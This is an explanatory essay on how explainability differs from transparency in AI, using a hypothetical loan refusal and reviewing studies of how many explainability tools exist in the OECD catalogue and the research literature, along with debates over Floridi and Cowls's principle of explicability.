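# Explainability tools for AI: whether they are scarce, and how explainability differs from transparency

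## What explanation tools do, with a loan refusal as the example

Explainability is the ability of an AI system, or of a tool applied to it, to give people an understandable account of how or why the system produced an output. Explainability tools are the software, procedures and training that help people get such an account. The research field behind the software is called explainable AI, or XAI. It grew because many of the most accurate AI systems work in ways that even experts cannot follow.

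Transparency, a related idea, means making information about a system available, such as its data, its design, its known limits and perhaps its code. A company can publish all of that, and a rejected applicant may still have no idea why the system turned them down. Not all writers distinguish transparency from explainability in this way, and some hardly distinguish them at all.

American lenders have used automated scoring for decades, and the law requires them to give reasons when they refuse someone. In a hypothetical case, a person with a low income and high debts applies for a loan. The lender's model gives the application an approval score of 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with an average of 0.70 for all applicants, and the lender refuses the loan.

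### How a model turns an application into a score

A model, in this sense, is a mathematical function that takes numbers describing the applicant and returns a score. The score also depends on the model's parameters, often called weights. A training program sets these numbers automatically. It compares the model's outputs for past loans with what the borrowers went on to do, and adjusts the parameters until the outputs fit the records.

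The traditional method in lending is logistic regression, and with two inputs anyone can work it on paper. The model first computes a sum:

z = b₀ + b₁ × income + b₂ × debt

It then squeezes z into the range from 0 to 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose training produced b₀ = 0.85, b₁ = 1.24 and b₂ = −1.00, and the model measures income and debt in steps above or below the average. Someone average on both has z = 0.85, which gives a score of 0.70. The refused applicant is one step below average on income and one step above it on debt, so z = 0.85 − 1.24 − 1.00 = −1.39, and the score is 0.20. Both facts lowered the score, income a little more than debt. Because the model has only these three parameters, the lender can work this out without a special tool.

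The lender in this example, however, uses a complex model, meaning one with too many interacting parts for a person to follow its computation. Real banks have been moving toward such models, mainly for accuracy. According to the *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026), which the US nonprofit FinRegLab developed in discussions with banks, logistic regression generally assumes fairly stable relationships between inputs and outcomes, but borrowers don't always fit that assumption. Risk may rise slowly with the ratio of debt to income and then jump past some threshold. A missed payment on a card the customer hardly uses may indicate much less risk than one on a card in regular use. People who use a moderate share of their available credit can be safer than people who use almost none.

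Machine learning methods find such patterns automatically, but a model that contains them has no single weight for debt that someone could look up. How much the debt hurts this applicant's chances depends on the applicant's income and everything else in the file.

### Why visible parameters may explain nothing

A neural network, one common type of complex model, passes its inputs through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by learned weights and then applies a nonlinear function. *Methods Overview*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's textbook on interpretable machine learning, says that a single prediction can take millions of multiplications, depending on the network, and that a human has no chance of following them from input to output.

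AI models are hard to explain even when their weights are public. In October 2026 the French company Mistral released the weights of Mistral Large 4, a model with one trillion parameters. Anyone with enough storage can inspect every number in it, but the numbers are unlabelled, and what each one contributes depends on a great many others. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), written for the Bank for International Settlements, notes that people with access to public weights still struggle to assess how a large language model will behave and where its limits lie. Anthropic has full access to its own language models, yet its research page, *Transformer Circuits Thread*, opens with the remark that "nobody really knows how they work internally".

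A credit model is far smaller than these, and FinRegLab reports that banks do not widely use generative AI to decide on loans. But a model with far fewer than a trillion parameters can still be too complex to understand. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite work suggesting that people can understand only about seven rules at a time. A random forest, a popular method in credit research, easily exceeds that number. It takes a vote among many decision trees, each a short series of if-then conditions. Davis, Lo and colleagues (2023) point out in *Explainable Machine Learning Models of Consumer Credit Risk* that one can read the conditions in each tree but cannot interpret the combination of all the trees.

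People often call such models black boxes. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) applies the term both to models whose calculations are too complicated for a human to understand and to models that are proprietary. Publishing a model solves the problem of secrecy but does not make its calculations easier to understand. A lender that bought its scoring model from an outside vendor may face both problems, because the vendor will not disclose the model and the lender could not understand it even with access.

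### What four people would ask about the refusal

Other people besides the applicant have questions about the 0.20. Arya, Bellamy and colleagues at IBM (2019) worked through a very similar loan case in *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* and concluded that no single kind of explanation suits everyone involved. The table separates the likely questions that the lender could answer by handing over information it already has from those that would require it to work out something about how the model reached its scores.

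| Who asks | Disclosure is enough | An explanation is necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant | Did a computer score my application? What data did it use, and are they correct? | Which facts counted most against me? What would I have to change to get the loan? |
| Loan officer | How accurate is the model, and for which applicants is it known to be unreliable? | Does this 0.20 rest on sensible grounds, or should I overrule it? |
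| Developer | Which data and settings produced this version of the model? How often is it wrong? | What patterns has the model picked up, and do any of them come from faulty data? |
| Regulator | Who tested the model, how, and who answers for it? | How does the model treat income and debt across all applicants, and are those relationships sound? |

Some questions belong in both columns. A regulator who suspects discrimination can learn a lot by comparing refusal rates between groups, which requires only records of outcomes. To find out why the rates differ, the regulator has to look at what the model does with its inputs.

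American refusal letters can contain the two kinds of answer close together. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US agency, publishes sample letters for lenders. A lender can use the text in its *Regulation B Sample Form* (2022) to tell an applicant that a scoring system assigns numerical values to items of information, and that these values come from the repayment histories of large numbers of customers. This is disclosure, and every refused applicant could get the same paragraph.

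The CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002* also lists reasons for the lender to tick, including "Income insufficient for amount of credit requested" and "Excessive obligations in relation to income". Either might fit the applicant with the 0.20. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires the "principal reasons" for a refusal, so the lender has to know which inputs did most to lower this particular score, and with a complex model it needs an explanation to find out. FinRegLab observes that such requirements force lenders to analyse which inputs play the biggest role for individual applicants. Even if "excessive obligations" is the right reason, the applicant still doesn't learn how much less debt would have been enough.

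The four people can also want incompatible things. A regulator or auditor may insist on rigorous, formal documentation, and *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) warns that this can conflict with the simplicity that end users look for. A page that satisfies the bank's examiner may be useless to the applicant. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019) found through interviews that explanations of individual decisions went overwhelmingly to engineers and data scientists, who used them to check models before release, rather than to the people affected. Those interviews are now seven years old, but they are a reason not to assume that an explanation tool is meant to help the person the decision affects.

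### One decision or the whole model

The applicant and the loan officer want what researchers call a local explanation, an account of a single output. The regulator mostly wants a global explanation, which describes how the model behaves in general, and the developer is likely to want some of each. Neither kind can replace the other. For example, payment history might matter most across all the lender's customers but have played no part in this refusal, because this applicant has always paid on time.

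The IBM team matched the method to what each person needed. For the loan officer, they suggested a program that searches the lender's records for similar applicants, so that the officer can see how those cases turned out. For the refused applicant, they suggested a method that picks out the few features the decision depended on. For a bank executive who cares about the model's overall logic, they proposed a surrogate, which is a second, simpler model that approximates the complex one and that a person can read.

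### Readable models and post-hoc explanations

A lender that wants explanations can use a model simple enough to read, such as the two-input formula above or a small decision tree. Or it can keep its complex model and use post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces afterward without changing the model.

One post-hoc method, feature attribution, gives each input a number for its share in the output, so the lender might learn how much of the gap between 0.70 and 0.20 to attribute to debt. Another, counterfactual explanation, identifies a small change that would have reversed the decision. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues give the example of telling a mortgage applicant that the bank would have approved the loan if their average debt had been 15% lower, and suggest that laypeople may find this more useful than a technical account.

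Because the explanation comes from outside the model, it can be wrong about the model. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model actually computed. Suppose an attribution method attributes a refusal mainly to the applicant's debt, when low income had the larger effect on the model's output. The explanation sounds reasonable, so the loan officer accepts it. The applicant spends a year paying off debt, applies again and is refused again. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of research on the inner workings of neural networks, likewise distinguishes interpretations that capture the real causes of a model's behaviour from justifications that are merely convincing.

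With a readable model this problem mostly disappears, since the model's computation is itself the explanation. This is a large part of why the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin favors such models. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she argued that explaining black boxes is likely to perpetuate bad practice, and that developers should build interpretable models from the start for serious decisions. On this view, a shortage of post-hoc tools would matter little.

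The usual reply is that simple models predict less well. Davis and colleagues measured the difference using data on home equity credit lines from FICO, the American credit-scoring company. Their neural network predicted FICO's label of creditworthy or not with 74.75% accuracy, while a single rule managed about 70% and two simple rules up to 72%. The best readable model was therefore roughly three percentage points less accurate, though they describe their models as proofs of concept. That loss of accuracy may be acceptable in exchange for a reason one can trust, but a bank with millions of customers might disagree, as might the creditworthy people whom the weaker model turns away.

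Readability is also a matter of degree. FinRegLab notes that models sold as inherently interpretable can still involve complex mathematics. Molnar's *Methods Overview* would call only very short trees and very sparse regressions "entirely interpretable", if anything. A logistic regression with hundreds of inputs has the same form as the two-input formula, and a reader can still look up each weight, but few people could keep the whole model in mind.

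### Technical, procedural and educational tools

People use the word "tool" for more than software. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs a public *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, in which the word covers almost anything that helps to make AI more trustworthy, from code to staff workshops. The catalogue divides tools into technical, procedural and educational ones, categories that came out of a survey of people working on trustworthy AI. The OECD's *What are the tools for implementing trustworthy AI?* gives a real example of each: a LinkedIn software toolkit for reducing bias (technical), an ethics certification programme from an engineers' association (procedural), and a Danish government game that teaches businesses about responsible AI (educational).

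The hypothetical lender could use all three kinds of tool to explain its refusal. A program that computes feature attributions is a technical tool. A rule that staff must check the stated reasons against the model before sending a refusal letter is procedural, and a course that teaches loan officers what they can and cannot learn from an attribution is educational. Each kind can also serve transparency. For example, a standard form for recording what data went into the model is a procedural tool that supports transparency but doesn't explain any decision.

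*A Critical Analysis of Trustworthy AI Tools* (Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues, 2026) found many tools for transparency in an OECD catalogue and comparatively few for explainability. Explainability tools may really be scarce, which could be because complex models are too hard to explain in human terms, or because developers supply what laws and buyers ask for, which might be a good deal of disclosure and not much explanation. They may also only look scarce because definitions are confused and explainability tools are listed under transparency.

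## How many explainability tools exist, and why the counts disagree

Papademas and colleagues examined the OECD catalogue on 17 July 2025, when it held 938 tools. Each tool has labels for the objectives it supports, such as fairness or privacy. They counted the labels and found that transparency was the most common, followed by fairness and robustness. Explainability, digital security and environmental sustainability were far less common.

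Explainability is uncommon in all three types of tool. Most technical tools address transparency, robustness or fairness. Procedural tools deal mainly with transparency, fairness and privacy, and few give an organisation steps for making sure somebody can explain its model. Educational tools are the rarest type overall, and few cover explainability. The catalogue also includes 24 trust marks, certifications that a company can earn by meeting set criteria, and few of them aim for explainability.

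Papademas and colleagues wrote that the result "might reflect" technical difficulty and some ambiguity between explainability and transparency. They also suggested that explaining decisions often takes custom work, which is hard to package as a general software library. And organisations may find it more feasible to publish information than to make decisions understandable. The study only counted labels, so it could not test any of these ideas.

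The ambiguity is also a problem for the count. The researchers used the OECD's labels without recoding the entries, which they list as a limitation. If people can't reliably tell explainability from transparency, the people and programs that labelled the 938 tools may also have confused the two, and some of the gap could come from how they labelled ambiguous tools. The paper's example of a transparency tool is one that documents "model decision processes or data provenance". Recording where data came from is plainly disclosure, but a tool that documents how a model reaches its decisions could just as well be labelled an explainability tool.

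An earlier study, *The Different Faces of AI Ethics Across the World* (Tidjon and Khomh, 2022), also found a shortage. Tidjon and Khomh collected 121 resources for putting AI principles into practice, including laws, guidelines, checklists, courses and software. They concluded that most of the software dealt with fairness and bias, and only a few programs targeted explainability, interpretability, security or privacy.

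Explainability tools seem "few" only by comparison in Tidjon and Khomh's list of 28 programs. About six, more than a fifth, are for explaining models, while roughly twice as many deal with fairness. Only two of the 28 descriptions mention transparency, which Tidjon and Khomh place among the principles that lack tools, with explainability software covering part of the need. The OECD catalogue shows the reverse pattern. The two studies agree better on education, where one of the ten courses that Tidjon and Khomh list has explainable AI in its title.

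### Reviews that found plenty

In 2019 the complaint was that there were too many explainability tools, at least compared with other AI ethics tools. In *From What to How*, Morley, Floridi and colleagues (2019) searched research databases and the web for tools that might help developers apply ethics to machine learning. They got more than 1,000 results, reviewed 425 sources and sorted the tools into a grid of five ethical principles and seven stages of development, from the business case to monitoring after release.

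One of the five principles was explicability, which combines intelligibility (how does it work?) and accountability (who is responsible for the way it works?). The grid's square for explicability and testing had the widest choice of tools. Most of them were statistical, including LIME and SHAP, two popular programs for post-hoc explanation. The search terms had included "transparency" but not "explainability", so the wide choice of explanation tools was not simply a result of searching for them.

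Morley and colleagues called this an "overreliance" on explicability and gave two main reasons for it. Interpreting an algorithm's decision looks like a problem mathematics can solve, so it attracts people who want a technical fix. Explicability also seems to help with the other four principles, since a system people can understand is easier to check for unfairness or harm.

The first reason, that explanation tools were plentiful because the problem was tractable, is nearly the opposite of the one given seven years later. In 2026, Papademas and colleagues wrote that tools are scarce because the problem is hard. Both can be true if "the problem" means two things. Programmers can write code that assigns a number to each input of almost any model, and many have. It is harder to give someone who was refused a loan an explanation they can understand and use. Morley and colleagues themselves thought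 in 2019 that, despite the number of tools, programs like LIME and SHAP did not really succeed in helping developers give people meaningful explanations.

The grid shows where the tools are concentrated but doesn't give each category's share. A later analysis re-sorted the 106 references behind the grid by the issue each one addresses, producing 115 issue labels. Privacy accounted for 19% of the labels, fairness and bias for 18%, and explainability for 16%. By this measure, explainability was one of three well-supplied aims. Because the analysis used the same references as the grid, it isn't independent support for the 2019 finding.

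*Applying the ethics of AI* (Ortega-Bolaños, Bernal-Salcedo and colleagues, 2024) provides better evidence because it is based on new searches. It identified 352 tools from 2015 to 2022 and linked 124 of them to explicability. Only justice (167) and non-maleficence, or the avoidance of harm (159), had more tools, while autonomy had 36.

Most of the tools support several principles, so explicability's share depends on whether it is calculated from tools or labels. The 352 tools received 607 principle labels in total, and explicability applies to 35% of the tools but makes up only 20% of the labels. Comparing the 35% with the 16% from the 2019 references would overstate the growth in explanation tools, because much of the difference comes from dividing by tools in one case and by labels in the other.

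The review's narrower labels are more informative. It tied 105 tools to interpretability and 92 to explicability in a narrower sense. If all of these fall under the broad principle, at least 73 have both labels, because the total is only 124. About 64% of the tools for the broad principle were technical, compared with 44% of those for justice. Of the 124 tools, 92 were useful for performance evaluation, which is consistent with the large number of tools that Morley and colleagues found under testing.

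Ortega-Bolaños and colleagues assigned principles to tools largely based on the tools' own descriptions, and they acknowledge that their background in engineering and computer science may have biased the results. They also use terms inconsistently. One table lists explicability and interpretability as parts of transparency, while another matches transparency and explainability to the principle of explicability.

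Both reviews looked mainly in the research literature, where explanation software is likely to appear because explainable AI is an academic field whose researchers publish their methods. Ortega-Bolaños and colleagues found that universities produced more tools than any other sector, and 217 of their 352 resources included a research article. They tried to exclude papers whose code had no effective practical use, so their count is not just a tally of publications. But a company's internal checklist or a trade association's certificate is much less likely to appear in a literature search than in a catalogue that invites submissions.

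### How tools get into the OECD catalogue

People can submit tools to the catalogue whether or not they created them. The OECD also runs an automated process that collects only popular projects from GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and enters them as technical tools. The OECD measures popularity by stars, which users give to projects they like or want to keep track of, and forks, which are copies that other programmers make to work on.

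The OECD's page gives two different thresholds for including a project in its catalogue. In one place, a project has to be in the 99th percentile for stars and forks. In another, it has to be in the 90th percentile "for each AI principle". Out of 2,000 projects, the first rule would admit about 20 and the second about 200. The rule may have changed and the page been only partly updated, but readers can't work out how many explanation libraries the catalogue leaves out without knowing which rule applied.

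The count could also depend on what "for each AI principle" means. The OECD has five official AI principles, and Tidjon and Khomh list "transparency and explainability" as one of them. If the process ranks projects within each of the five, explanation libraries are ranked against popular transparency projects, and some may be left out. If it uses a finer list in which explainability is separate, the top explanation libraries are included regardless of how transparency projects rank.

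ChatGPT then labels each project with the principles it serves, its purpose, the stage of development it suits and its intended users. Reviewers check the quality of the data, but the OECD gives no figure for how often they change a label. The missing figure may hardly matter for a project on fairness, since the description usually includes the word "fairness". Explanation tools are harder to label, because their makers tend to use both "explainability" and "transparency". The catalogue's entry for LIME, for example, describes it as a method to enhance "explainability and transparency".

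The catalogue lists metrics separately from tools, and OECD staff file some explanation methods as metrics. One example is LEMNA, which uses a simpler model to approximate a small region of a deep-learning model. Papademas and colleagues counted only tools, so their count of 938 would leave out any explanation method that the catalogue lists only as a metric.

The OECD also asks organisations to update their entries and deletes any that go two years without an update. This keeps out abandoned projects, but it can also remove finished tools that still work. LIME dates from 2016 and SHAP from 2017, and a library of that age may work well without anyone thinking to refresh its entry. A new checklist for a new law can't be deleted under this rule during its first two years in the catalogue.

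The catalogue's newest entries suggest that it is moving away from explanation. In mid-November 2026, the first 20 tools on the OECD's list were ones it had added between 12 October and 12 November. None of their descriptions mentions explaining a model's outputs. Three measure bias. Several help companies keep records or meet legal duties, such as a Korean program that logs what an AI system does. At least six are about security, including a benchmark for attacks that get around a language model's safeguards and a tool for proving that a graphics chip is genuine.

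Twenty tools are too few to establish a trend, but security, one of the neglected objectives in the July 2025 data, is now among the most common topics on the list. Most of the new technical entries deal with language models and the agents built on them. These barely existed when Morley and colleagues did their search, and Ortega-Bolaños and colleagues largely missed them by stopping at 2022. Some of the drop in explainability's share may therefore come from growth in other tools rather than a fall in the number of explanation tools.

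A small share of a large catalogue can also be many tools. Sixteen percent of 115 labels is about 18. If a hypothetical 5% of the catalogue's 938 tools had the explainability label, that would be about 47. Explainability tools could therefore be called "scarce" in a later count that includes more of them than an earlier count that showed an excess.

### Four tools under different labels

How much labels alone can do is easiest to see with a very small collection. Suppose a catalogue has four tools:

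- a software library that computes feature attributions, like SHAP
- a template for a model card, a short document that sets out facts about a model such as its intended use and tested accuracy
- a version log, which records each change to the model and its training data
- a written "AI explainability statement"

The last of these is based on a real entry. The OECD's *AI Explainability Statement* is a public document in which an organisation describes why, when and how it uses AI, and how it governs the risks. The entry describes it as a way to help the people affected understand what is happening. But an organisation could give every customer the same statement, and the description doesn't require it to explain any particular output. By the definitions used here, the statement is mostly a transparency tool, despite its name.

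The table shows four ways to label the collection. The first goes by what each tool does and allows one label per tool. The second does the same but allows two. The third goes by name, and the fourth uses explicability as a single category.

| Tool | By function, one label | By function, several labels | By name | Explicability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution library | Explainability | Explainability and transparency | Explainability | Explicability |
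| Model-card template | Transparency | Transparency | Transparency | Explicability |
| Version log | Transparency | Transparency | Transparency | Explicability |
| AI explainability statement | Transparency | Transparency | Explainability | Explicability |
| Result | 1 explainability, 3 transparency | 1 explainability, 4 transparency | 2 explainability, 2 transparency | 4 explicability |

The second column may be closest to the OECD's practice, since the OECD's tools can have several objectives. Labelling tools this way favours transparency. Almost any explanation makes some information available, so a labeller can reasonably add "transparency" to an explanation tool, but few would add "explainability" to a version log. If most explanation tools get both labels and most disclosure tools get only one, transparency will have the higher count even in a catalogue with equal numbers of each.

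The fourth column follows Morley and colleagues, who divided explicability into traceability (documenting the data and processes behind a system's decisions), explainability and interpretability. The version log belongs under traceability and the attribution library under explainability. The model card is harder to place because they also put documentation of a system's accuracy under non-maleficence, so a strict labeller might split the card between two principles.

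The choice of labels can reverse a ranking. An imaginary catalogue of 100 tools, each with one label, might have 33 for transparency, 30 for fairness, 25 for robustness and 12 for explainability. Papademas and colleagues found the same order, with explainability well behind. Merging transparency and explainability into a single category, explicability, would make it the largest, with 45 tools. From the same catalogue, one researcher could report a shortage of explainability tools and another an overreliance on explicability.

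But labels can't account for the whole disagreement. The skew that Morley and colleagues complained of specifically concerned post-hoc explanations, and LIME and SHAP are explainability tools under any sensible scheme. So are the 105 tools that Ortega-Bolaños and colleagues tied to interpretability, and the half-dozen explanation programs among the 28 that Tidjon and Khomh listed. The supply of explanation software is therefore not obviously small. The evidence for a shortage is stronger for the other two types of tool. No review found many checklists, standards or courses that help an organisation explain its systems to people, and the tilt in the labels seems less likely to be hiding them, because a course on interpreting a model's outputs would probably have that in its title.

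To determine the size of the gap, someone would have to read what each tool in a sample of the OECD's transparency tools does and classify it using written definitions. Preferably, two people would label the tools separately so that their agreement could be measured. If a fifth of the sample gave people reasons for a model's outputs, much of the reported shortage would disappear.

### Whether the tools work

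A tool can appear in all of these counts without anyone having checked that it works. RAND's *Examining the landscape of tools for trustworthy AI*, a May 2024 study for the British government, identified more than 230 tools in the UK and the US and found "limited evidence about the formal assessment" of them. It recommended building assessment into the development and use of tools, and having people in both countries use a common vocabulary.

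RAND also found that American tools tend to be technical and British ones procedural. The UK government's collection of AI assurance techniques is one of the OECD catalogue's partners, so the catalogue might have fewer explanation libraries if much of its material is British.

The reviews that found many tools also expressed reservations about them. According to Morley and colleagues, the vast majority offered little help on how to use them in practice. Even when the code was open, the documentation was often limited and the tool took a lot of skill to use. Ortega-Bolaños and colleagues graded tools on a five-level scale, using criteria such as functionality, documentation and updates. These grades help developers choose between libraries, but a tool with excellent documentation and regular updates can still wrongly explain why a model refused a loan.

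*Risky Analysis* (Kaye and Dixon, 2023), a report from the World Privacy Forum, an American research group, raises the concern that some tools do harm. It examines AI governance tools published by governments and international bodies, from questionnaires to software. It finds that some recommend methods that are unsuitable or "off-label", a medical term for prescribing a drug for something other than its approved use. A poor tool can give an organisation false confidence in a system it would otherwise have watched more closely.

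VentureBeat's *Many AI governance tools include faulty AI fixes, report finds* reported that 38% of 18 reviewed tools, or about seven, contained "faulty fixes", particularly for fairness and explainability. This is enough to show that official endorsement doesn't guarantee a sound method, but the sample is far too small to estimate how common the problem is among the hundreds of tools in the OECD catalogue.

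The researchers also checked that catalogue and found 15 entries that used or referred to SHAP, LIME or the four-fifths rule, according to IAPP's *The well-intentioned debiasing methods that hamper AI governance tools*. The four-fifths rule is an American rule of thumb that flags possible hiring discrimination when one group's selection rate is less than 80% of the highest group's. The count of 15 could overstate how many entries are faulty, because an entry may refer to SHAP without relying on it, or may use it sensibly.

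Ortega-Bolaños and colleagues singled out SHAP as one of the notable tools from universities, though others regard it as a warning sign. Kaye and Dixon's sources for their report included Rudin, who would rather replace black boxes than explain them. A developer who uses SHAP to look for bugs might have given them a more favorable opinion of it. However, Bank Underground's *Explainability in machine learning* (2026) questions an assumption behind such methods. If those doubts are justified, some of the software that makes explainability tools seem plentiful should not be counted.

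Karine Perset, who leads the OECD's work on AI governance, told the IAPP that her organisation agreed with the concerns but could not vet every tool. According to the catalogue's page, the OECD Secretariat vets submissions for accuracy and objectivity, but a disclaimer at the bottom describes the tools as "not vetted or endorsed". Presumably the staff check that each entry describes its tool fairly and leave others to judge whether the tool is any good.

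The catalogue lets users report how a tool worked for them, but the page for the OECD's listed explainability statement has no such reports.

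## Floridi and Cowls's principle of explicability, its critics and its defenders

Morley and colleagues sorted AI ethics tools into a grid with a row for each of five principles. Four come from medical ethics. Floridi and Cowls (2019) argued for adding the fifth, explicability, in *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society*. Papademas and colleagues cite that paper when they suggest that the difference between explainability and transparency is unclear.

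### From 47 principles to five

By 2018 companies, governments and other bodies had published a great many lists of principles for AI. Floridi and Cowls feared a "market for principles", in which an organisation could shop for the list it liked best, and they wanted to know how far the lists agreed. They picked six recent documents from reputable bodies:

- the Asilomar AI Principles, which came out of a 2017 conference
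- the Montreal Declaration for Responsible AI
- a treatise on ethical design from the engineers' association IEEE
- a statement by the European Group on Ethics, which advises the European Commission
- a report by a House of Lords committee
- the tenets of the Partnership on AI, whose members include companies, academics and civil society groups

Floridi and Cowls counted 47 principles across the six documents, after leaving some out. They excluded the five of Asilomar's 23 principles that concern how to run AI research, and used only three of the Partnership's eight tenets. The House of Lords contributed five principles, and the other three documents supplied the remaining 21. Asilomar alone accounts for 18 of the 47, or 38%.

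Floridi and Cowls organised the material using a scheme that medical ethicists have used since the 1970s, when Tom Beauchamp and James Childress proposed four principles: beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (avoiding harm), respect for autonomy (letting people make their own decisions) and justice (sharing benefits and burdens fairly). Much of the content of the six documents fits under these principles. For example, statements about well-being and the common good went under beneficence, and warnings about privacy and misuse went under non-maleficence.

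The remaining demand is that people be able to understand how AI systems reach decisions and hold someone to account for those decisions. According to Floridi and Cowls, all six documents make this demand, whereas only four explicitly mention autonomy.

Floridi and Cowls explain the gap by asking whether "we" are the doctor or the patient. They answer that with AI we could be either, and that the situation is unequal because a small fraction of humanity is developing technology that changes the lives of almost everyone else. Their fifth principle therefore requires explaining both how a system works (intelligibility) and who is responsible for how it works (accountability). The explanation of how it works has to make sense to patients and customers as well as to designers and engineers.

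Floridi and Cowls call explicability "the crucial missing piece of the AI ethics jigsaw" because they think the other four principles depend on it. To make sure that AI does good and avoids harm, people have to understand what good and harm it is doing. To protect their autonomy, they have to know how an AI system would act in their place before deciding whether to let it. To achieve justice, they have to know whom to hold accountable after a serious failure, which requires some understanding of why it happened.

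A much-discussed medical case supports the point about harm. A model for predicting deaths from pneumonia learned that patients with asthma were at lower risk. This was true in its data, but only because hospitals had treated those patients especially aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat at home would have endangered patients with asthma, and people could foresee this only if they knew what the model had learned.

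In other cases, less detailed knowledge is enough. A bank deciding whether to replace its loan officers with a model may care more about how often the model is wrong than about how it computes a score. So the four principles require people to know things about AI systems, but disclosure can supply some of that knowledge. The argument does not require every system to explain every output.

### Several terms under one name

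The framework first appeared a year earlier in *AI4People—An Ethical Framework for a Good AI Society* (Floridi, Cowls and colleagues, 2018). AI4People was a European forum on the social impact of AI, and Floridi chaired its scientific committee. Both papers list the terms the six documents use for what the authors call explicability.

| Document | Terms listed in 2018 | Terms listed in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
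| Asilomar AI Principles | transparency | transparency |
| Montreal Declaration | none | none |
| IEEE treatise | transparency, accountability | transparency, accountability |
| European Group on Ethics | accountability | transparency |
| House of Lords committee | intelligibility | intelligibility |
| Partnership on AI | understandable and interpretable | understandable and interpretable |

The earlier paper matches the European Group on Ethics with "accountability" and the later one with "transparency", and neither explains the change. Perhaps the group's statement supports both readings. Neither paper gives a term for the Montreal Declaration, although Floridi and Cowls say that all six documents express the idea of explicability.

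Documents that set out AI principles mix transparency with explainability. Robbins (2019) quotes the two Asilomar principles with "transparency" in their names in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*. One requires that people be able to find out why an AI system caused harm. The other requires that a system involved in a court's decision provide a satisfactory explanation that a competent human can check. Both are demands for explainability under the definitions used here.

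The 2018 paper also uses several names for one proposal. In their fourth recommendation, Floridi and colleagues call for a framework to improve the "explicability" of AI systems that make socially significant decisions. They call it a framework for "AI explainability" in the fifth recommendation and for "intelligibility" in the seventh.

Floridi and Cowls were looking for what the documents had in common, so it made sense to group similar demands. But their paper never uses the word "explainability", and it mentions "transparency" only to report the wording of other documents. The paper is good evidence that people use many terms for related ideas. It can't help decide whether a particular tool serves transparency or explainability, because it distinguishes only between knowing how a system works and knowing who is responsible for it, and a model card and a feature attribution both partly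 answer the question of how a system works.

Robbins, who opposes the principle, does distinguish explanation from other kinds of transparency. He writes that people who ask for transparency about the reasons for a decision are asking for an explanation, while those who ask for transparency about training data or development want something else. A developer can be open about the data without being able to explain any decision the system makes.

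The framework became influential anyway. According to Floridi and Cowls, the European Commission's expert group on AI largely adopted it in its 2019 ethics guidelines, which then influenced the OECD principles that 42 countries signed up to. They present both documents as containing the five principles. Floridi also sat on the expert group, so this isn't independent confirmation. The education researcher Stephen Downes rejects the idea of a global consensus. He finds that none of the supposedly shared principles is close to universal, and that some, including explainability and accountability, aren't ethical principles.

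### Whether explicability is a moral principle

Floridi had earlier made a similar point about transparency. In *The ethics of information transparency*, Turilli and Floridi (2009) argued that transparency is a "pro-ethical condition" rather than an ethical principle, and that it can enable or impair ethical principles. For example, a lender could justify refusing a loan by showing the applicant the files of similar customers who had defaulted. This would make the lender more transparent but violate those customers' privacy.

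Turilli and Floridi also distinguished data from information, and asked what sort of information an organisation should disclose to carry out the principles it is committed to. By that distinction, a bank that published a file of unlabelled model weights would release a lot of data but might tell its customers nothing.

The later papers describe only how explicability helps the other principles and no longer mention that it could interfere with them. That possibility reappeared in 2019 in the tool review, which Floridi co-authored. Morley and colleagues wrote there that explicability is not a moral principle like the other four and can be seen as a "second order principle" that matters because of its links to the rest. They credited this point to an anonymous reviewer. They added that a system could be explicable and still harm people's autonomy.

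If explicability only serves the other principles, it may not need a place on the list. Ursin et al. (2021, *Bioethics*) examined this question in radiology, one of the medical specialties where AI is most advanced. They read seven white papers and statements that radiology associations issued between 2018 and 2020. The associations wanted AI to be understandable mainly to avoid harming patients, justify diagnoses and build trust. The French radiologists went further and said that a doctor who can't explain an algorithm's result to the patient must not use it, even for a second opinion.

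Ursin and his co-authors concluded that medicine's existing principles already cover these demands. Doctors have to understand their tools because they have a duty not to harm people. They have to explain findings because patients can't give informed consent to something they don't understand. Justice also entitles patients to know why they have been denied care. Ursin and his co-authors worried that adding another principle would weaken the existing ones. Seven documents from radiology aren't enough to show that the same is true of lending or policing, but the argument doesn't depend much on radiology.

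They did see some value in naming explicability separately, as a reminder that communicating with patients takes more than disclosing information. Transparency, they wrote, mostly involves a negative duty not to withhold information, while explainability involves a positive duty to make it understandable. A lender that discloses everything to an applicant who can't make sense of it has fulfilled only the negative duty. In a later paper, Ursin, Lindner and Ropinski divided explicability into four levels, two of which are disclosure and explainability.

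Other critics argue more generally that a moral principle states something worth pursuing for its own sake, such as not harming people, whereas explanations are worth having because they help people achieve such things. If an opaque program improved a city's traffic lights and wronged nobody, they say, it would be strange to switch it off just because nobody could explain it. When a hospital has to choose between an accurate black box and a less accurate model that doctors can understand, these critics see a conflict between doing the most good and, for instance, respecting the patient's right to an informed choice, both of which the traditional principles already cover.

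The example assumes that somebody knows the traffic program wrongs nobody. It might make drivers in poorer districts wait longer, and the critics accept that such effects are hard to rule out without some understanding of the system. But the city could learn a lot by measuring waiting times, so even here it might not need an explanation of the program's decisions.

Defenders of explicability as a fifth principle reply that the critics define "principle" too narrowly. In an early version of Beauchamp and Childress's approach, principles sit between general moral theories and practical rules, and they are legitimate because people with different theories can all accept them. Explicability might qualify, because under most moral theories it would be wrong for a professional to rely on a tool they knew they couldn't understand, although doctors do prescribe some drugs without anyone fully knowing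 how they work.

A principle about other principles also has a precedent of sorts. In 2005 Joseph DeMarco proposed adding a "mutuality principle" to medical ethics, which tells people to look for ways to advance all the basic moral values together instead of sacrificing one to another. Like explicability, it is meant to help people apply the original four principles. DeMarco's proposal shows that such a principle makes sense, but it was only one author's proposal and doesn't show that medical ethics has accepted any.

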